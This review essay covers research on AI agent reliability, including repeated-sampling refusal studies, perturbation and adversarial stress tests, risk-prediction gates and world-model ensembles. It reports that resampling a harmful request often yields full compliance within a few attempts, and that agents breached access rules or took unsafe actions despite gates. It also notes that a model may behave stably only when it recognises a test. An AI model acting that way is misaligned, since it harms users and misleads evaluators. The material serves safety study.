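*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robust if it still succeeds when the wording, tools or surroundings change. It is predictable if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Its safety depends on how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much damage results.

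One study tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. Models that could solve a task often failed on some of the five attempts. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

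The consistency score doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. A task gets the full score only if all five runs end the same way, so an agent that fails all five times scores as high as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. A consistency test could have caught this, but not if the chatbot had given all ten the same illegal advice.

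The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety score is one minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity. An agent that did the most severe kind of damage in 1 per cent of tasks, and none in the rest, would therefore score 0.99.

Within model families, safety generally improved with size, but the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to which model is safer. The study scores consistency and safety separately, so it doesn't show whether the decisions an agent repeated were safer than those that varied.

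Larsen (2026) comes closer to that question in *The Instability of Safety* by repeating requests that a model should refuse. Each of four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, received 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. The temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and the seed fixes the random draws. Another language model then judged whether each response refused, complied partly or complied fully.

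| Model | Requests with more than one kind of decision | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 92.5% |

The most stable model, Gemma, refused least often and complied fully in about 7 per cent of its responses, while the least stable by this measure, Qwen 3, refused most often and complied fully in about 1 per cent. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the most stable of these four was not the safest.

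Within each model, stability was a better sign of safety. A model's decisions varied more on requests it complied with more often, so a stable decision was usually a refusal. This is partly because these models refuse most harmful requests. A model that always complied would be just as stable.

Stability and safety also differed in the temperature results. Llama gave mixed decisions on 5.1 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 per cent at temperature 1, yet full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that the more random responses were sometimes too incoherent to be useful.

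Some of the instability comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 seemed unstable on 81 requests, but on at least 9 of them it gave five identical responses that the judge labelled inconsistently. A second judge examined two of the models. Counting only the responses on which both judges agreed cut those models' share of unstable requests from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, perhaps because it is less clear that the model should refuse them.

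Unstable refusals are dangerous because a user can ask again. For about 13 per cent of the combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. In half of those cases, a user could expect to need no more than about two attempts to get full compliance. A check that released an answer only if several samples agreed would stop many of these responses, but it would still release answers to harmful requests with which the model always complied.

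### Rewording the task

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models performed well when tools failed or returned data in a new format, but many did worse when given paraphrased instructions.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compared the effects of changing a task's wording with those of changing its surroundings. They tested two agents, one running on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2, on programming, data processing and calling software functions. They paraphrased instructions, translated them into another language and back, and inserted irrelevant text. They also changed file formats, column headings and the place where an agent had to look up the problem. They scored consistency by how often pairs of runs both succeeded or both failed.

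This score was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90 when the wording changed. Some changes to an agent's environment did far more damage. When the functions used XML instead of JSON as their data format, the Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to 0.1 per cent because it kept writing malformed XML.

Steady behaviour can reveal little about whether an agent succeeds. In another test, Raj and colleagues moved the description of each programming problem to a mock issue tracker, from which the agent had to retrieve it. The Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to about 25 per cent, but it used its tools in almost the same proportions as before, scoring 0.93 out of 1 for similarity. On the data-processing tasks, the GPT-5-mini agent's mix of tools was even steadier, at 0.96 to 0.98, but its accuracy was low. Raj and colleagues conclude that its answers to the altered tasks were consistently wrong. The study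 measured success but not harm, so it doesn't show whether stable decisions were safer.

Language-model planners can also depend on names that should not matter. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes an automatic search for renamings that make even strong language-model planners fail. A conventional solver is more dependable in this respect because it gives the same solution whatever its variables are called, but it would plan something harmful just as consistently.

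A test must also try perturbations of several strengths, because a larger one is not always more disruptive. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) also measured accuracy, varying one difficulty at a time for agents finding their way around a map. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly accurate with a teleport every ten steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when the map contained small or moderate amounts of hidden structure, while Gemini 3 Pro improved at intermediate levels. A tester who tried only the mildest and most severe conditions could miss where an agent fails.

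### Noisy and missing observations

Robots and vehicles rely on sensors that can fail. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026) had language models drive a simulated car on a highway. At each step, the model chose to accelerate, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on. They froze the simulation at chosen moments and altered the description that the model received. Some alterations changed only the presentation, such as the order of the details. Others added noise or removed the cars' position, speed, acceleration or lane.

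These changes combine into 240 possible settings for each moment. The study used adaptive stress testing to find the troublesome ones without trying them all. In this method, a search program adds one change at a time and earns a reward for making the model's behaviour worse, which could be measured as either more varied actions or a lower driving score. The driving score falls when the car crashes.

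Each model answered every altered description five times. In the most thorough search for varied actions, the five answers included three or more different actions for about 60 per cent of the altered descriptions with Llama 3.2 3B, 52 per cent with Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24 per cent with Qwen 3 8B. Part of this variation is ordinary randomness, because the models also vary when the description stays the same. The thorough search also found descriptions that each produced a steady answer, but the answer differed between descriptions. Repeating a single description would miss this instability.

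Chakraborty and colleagues accept that some of these perturbations should lead to different actions. They also distinguish an inconsistent planner from one that consistently chooses actions leading to serious failures. For Llama, searching for low driving scores tended to reveal more of the confident but conflicting decisions than searching for variety did.

The results can help predict instability in new situations. For Qwen, the most thorough set of searches scored 85 at telling unstable moments from stable ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For Dolphin, the score was only 56. These scores measure how well the searches predict varied actions, and the study doesn't report whether stable decisions led to fewer crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues also warn that their method reveals little about a model that makes the same mistakes in every situation. The tested models were small,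 with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Altering the world model's predictions

Zhao and colleagues, who found that language models often fail to foresee risky steps, also tested how agents use predictions of risk. In their experiments, a language model acting as the agent proposes an action. A second call, usually to the same model, predicts whether the action will be risky and explains why. The agent either gets no predictions, can ask for them as advice, or must pass each action through a gate. If the gate blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another.

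The table shows the results for four models. Office safety is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent oversteps its permissions or mishandles information. The household figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed with every safety check confirmed.

| Model | Office safety: no predictions | Advice | Gate | Safe household tasks: no predictions | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
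| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved safety for all four models in the office but only for Gemini in the household. Compared with having no predictions, it used about six times as many tokens (units of text) per office task and about three times as many per household task. Advice made little consistent difference.

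Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. GPT-5.6-Terra's household score fell from 27.5 to 22.0 per cent when advice was available, but the model never asked for any, so the content of the predictions cannot have caused the drop. Either the offer of advice changed the model's behaviour or the difference is due to chance. Qwen's office safety score without predictions also varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs.

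Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions that went through the gate in the office tasks. They used five alterations:

- "Empty" removed the explanation and the suggested remedy.
- "Irrelevant" replaced the explanation with a readable but unrelated remark, such as a statement that the workspace contains several folders.
- "Filler" used uninformative text of about the same length as the original.
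- "Corrupt" garbled the important words.
- "Full inversion" turned a warning into an all-clear and an all-clear into a warning.

A separate test replaced the prediction with the result of carrying out the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

Qwen's safety score was 3.5 points higher with irrelevant explanations than with normal predictions, but its task-completion score was 10.5 points lower. GLM also became safer and less productive when its explanations were empty, irrelevant or corrupt. Gemini did worse on both safety and task completion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain from predictions doesn't prove that the agent used their content.

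This is right about the explanations, but four of the five alterations left the judgement "risky" or "not risky" unchanged, so the gate could still block dangerous actions without giving the agent a useful reason. That would also explain why Qwen and GLM completed less, since an agent told only that its proposal failed has to guess what to change. These four alterations test whether the agent needs the explanation, not whether the whole system depends on a correct warning.

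Full inversion does test that, because it also reverses the judgement. Inverted predictions gave all three models their highest safety scores, which looks alarming at first.

| Predictions at the gate | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
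| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

The completion scores may explain this. Most steps in an office task are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break a rule. Gemini had a perfect safety score but a completion score of only 4.7 out of 100. SafeCommit without probes also gained part of its safety by falling back in more than half of its episodes. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent got done.

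Even the sandbox didn't prevent every violation. It shows what one action does, but later actions can still undo a precaution or create a new risk. Only Gemini did clearly better with sandbox results than with normal predictions.

### Stable because the prediction doesn't matter

Suppose the world model predicts that an agent's draft report contains no private details about people, and the agent publishes it. A tester then inverts the prediction, so that the model's output is that the draft does contain private details, and the agent still publishes the report.

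A stability check would count this in the agent's favour, because the action survived a drastic change in the prediction. The agent may have checked the draft and known that the warning was false, or it may have ignored the prediction, in which case it would also have ignored a true warning. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household, so inverting all the available advice would not have changed any of its actions. It would have passed this kind of stability test perfectly, just as an agent that always does the same thing would pass any stability test, but the result would not have shown whether its actions were safe.

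An agent can also react to predictions without using them well. When the four models asked for advice in office tasks, they changed their next action in 88 to 95 per cent of the recorded cases, but their rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the model. In some recorded runs, the agent treated a prediction of no risk as permission to carry on. One agent had prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

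In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked it and advised switching off the strip, but the strip couldn't be switched off. The agent proposed pouring again, and although the strip was as dangerous as before, the world model now put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

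A tester can catch agents that stay stable when they shouldn't by including perturbations that ought to change the action. The agent should keep its choice when the tester rewords a harmless prediction, but stop or investigate when given a credible prediction that publishing will expose private details. If it acts the same way in both cases, we can't infer anything about the world model from its stability. A model that recognises a test may also be stable only during the test.

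Zhao and colleagues measured safety, but they report scores for whole tasks. They don't show which individual actions stayed the same when a prediction was inverted, or whether those actions were safer than the ones that changed.

### When learned world models disagree

An agent can also use several world models and treat differences between their predictions as a reason to stop. Engineers usually train the models in such an ensemble on the same data but start each from different random settings. The predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

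*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from PETS, which planned robot actions with an ensemble of probabilistic models. MOPO and MOReL, two influential methods from 2020, learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. If the reward is 5, the uncertainty is 3 and the penalty is twice the uncertainty, the step counts as −1. MOReL ends an imagined sequence of actions in a heavily penalised state once the sequence reaches a situation the models can't predict reliably.

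These methods respond to differences between models' predictions, whereas decision stability depends on whether the models lead to the same action, which they may do even when their predictions differ.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of why a single model isn't enough. A simulated car has to avoid two areas, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that area, it predicts that the car will suddenly appear somewhere safe. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat driving there as safe.

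UNISafe compares the predictions of an ensemble of models and treats too much disagreement as a failure. It also learns a fallback policy that steers the robot away from both known failures and situations where the models disagree too much. In three camera-based tasks, tested in simulation and on a real robot arm, it prevented failures even though the training data covered only some of the hazards. These experiments did measure safety, and using disagreement as a warning helped.

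Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold for disagreement. Because their calibration data contain only familiar situations, the method limits how often the system raises a false alarm in those situations but doesn't guarantee that the models will disagree in unfamiliar ones.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three world models for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The models predict the next state in an internal code computed from camera images. Khan and Šiljak translated that code into physical positions to compare the models' disagreement with the real error in the block's position.

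When the floor became slippery, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. The alarm went off in only 2 per cent of runs, below its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An unexpected shove made the physical error 11 times as large without raising disagreement. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

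Each model receives the speed of the robot's pusher as a number but has to infer the block's movement from images. Tests that altered these inputs showed that the models' predictions depend on the block's position but not on how it responded to earlier pushes, which would show that the floor was slippery. All three models therefore miss the change, much as different language models make the same mistakes. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to solve this, because models that don't use the relevant evidence have no basis for making different predictions.

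Disagreement ranked easy and hard predictions fairly well one step ahead in familiar conditions, with a correlation of 0.56 with the physical error. But over the long imagined sequences that a planner uses, its ranking was little better than chance. The experiment covers three lightly trained models and one simulated task. It measures prediction error, so it doesn't show how often a robot that relied on agreement would cause damage.

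A related problem affects safety filters that work on a model's internal representations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same representation. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either lets a dangerous action through or blocks a harmless one. Of three designs, the one with a separate encoder for safety information best distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it.

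An alternative is to compare predictions with what happens. On the slippery floor, the gap between the predicted and observed next state roughly doubled while disagreement fell. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as such gaps grow, because an overly optimistic model can delay an intervention until it is too late. The comparison gives an agent a warning that its own models can't provide, as long as its early mistakes are small. An agent about to drive onto thin ice would get the warning only after the ice had started to break.
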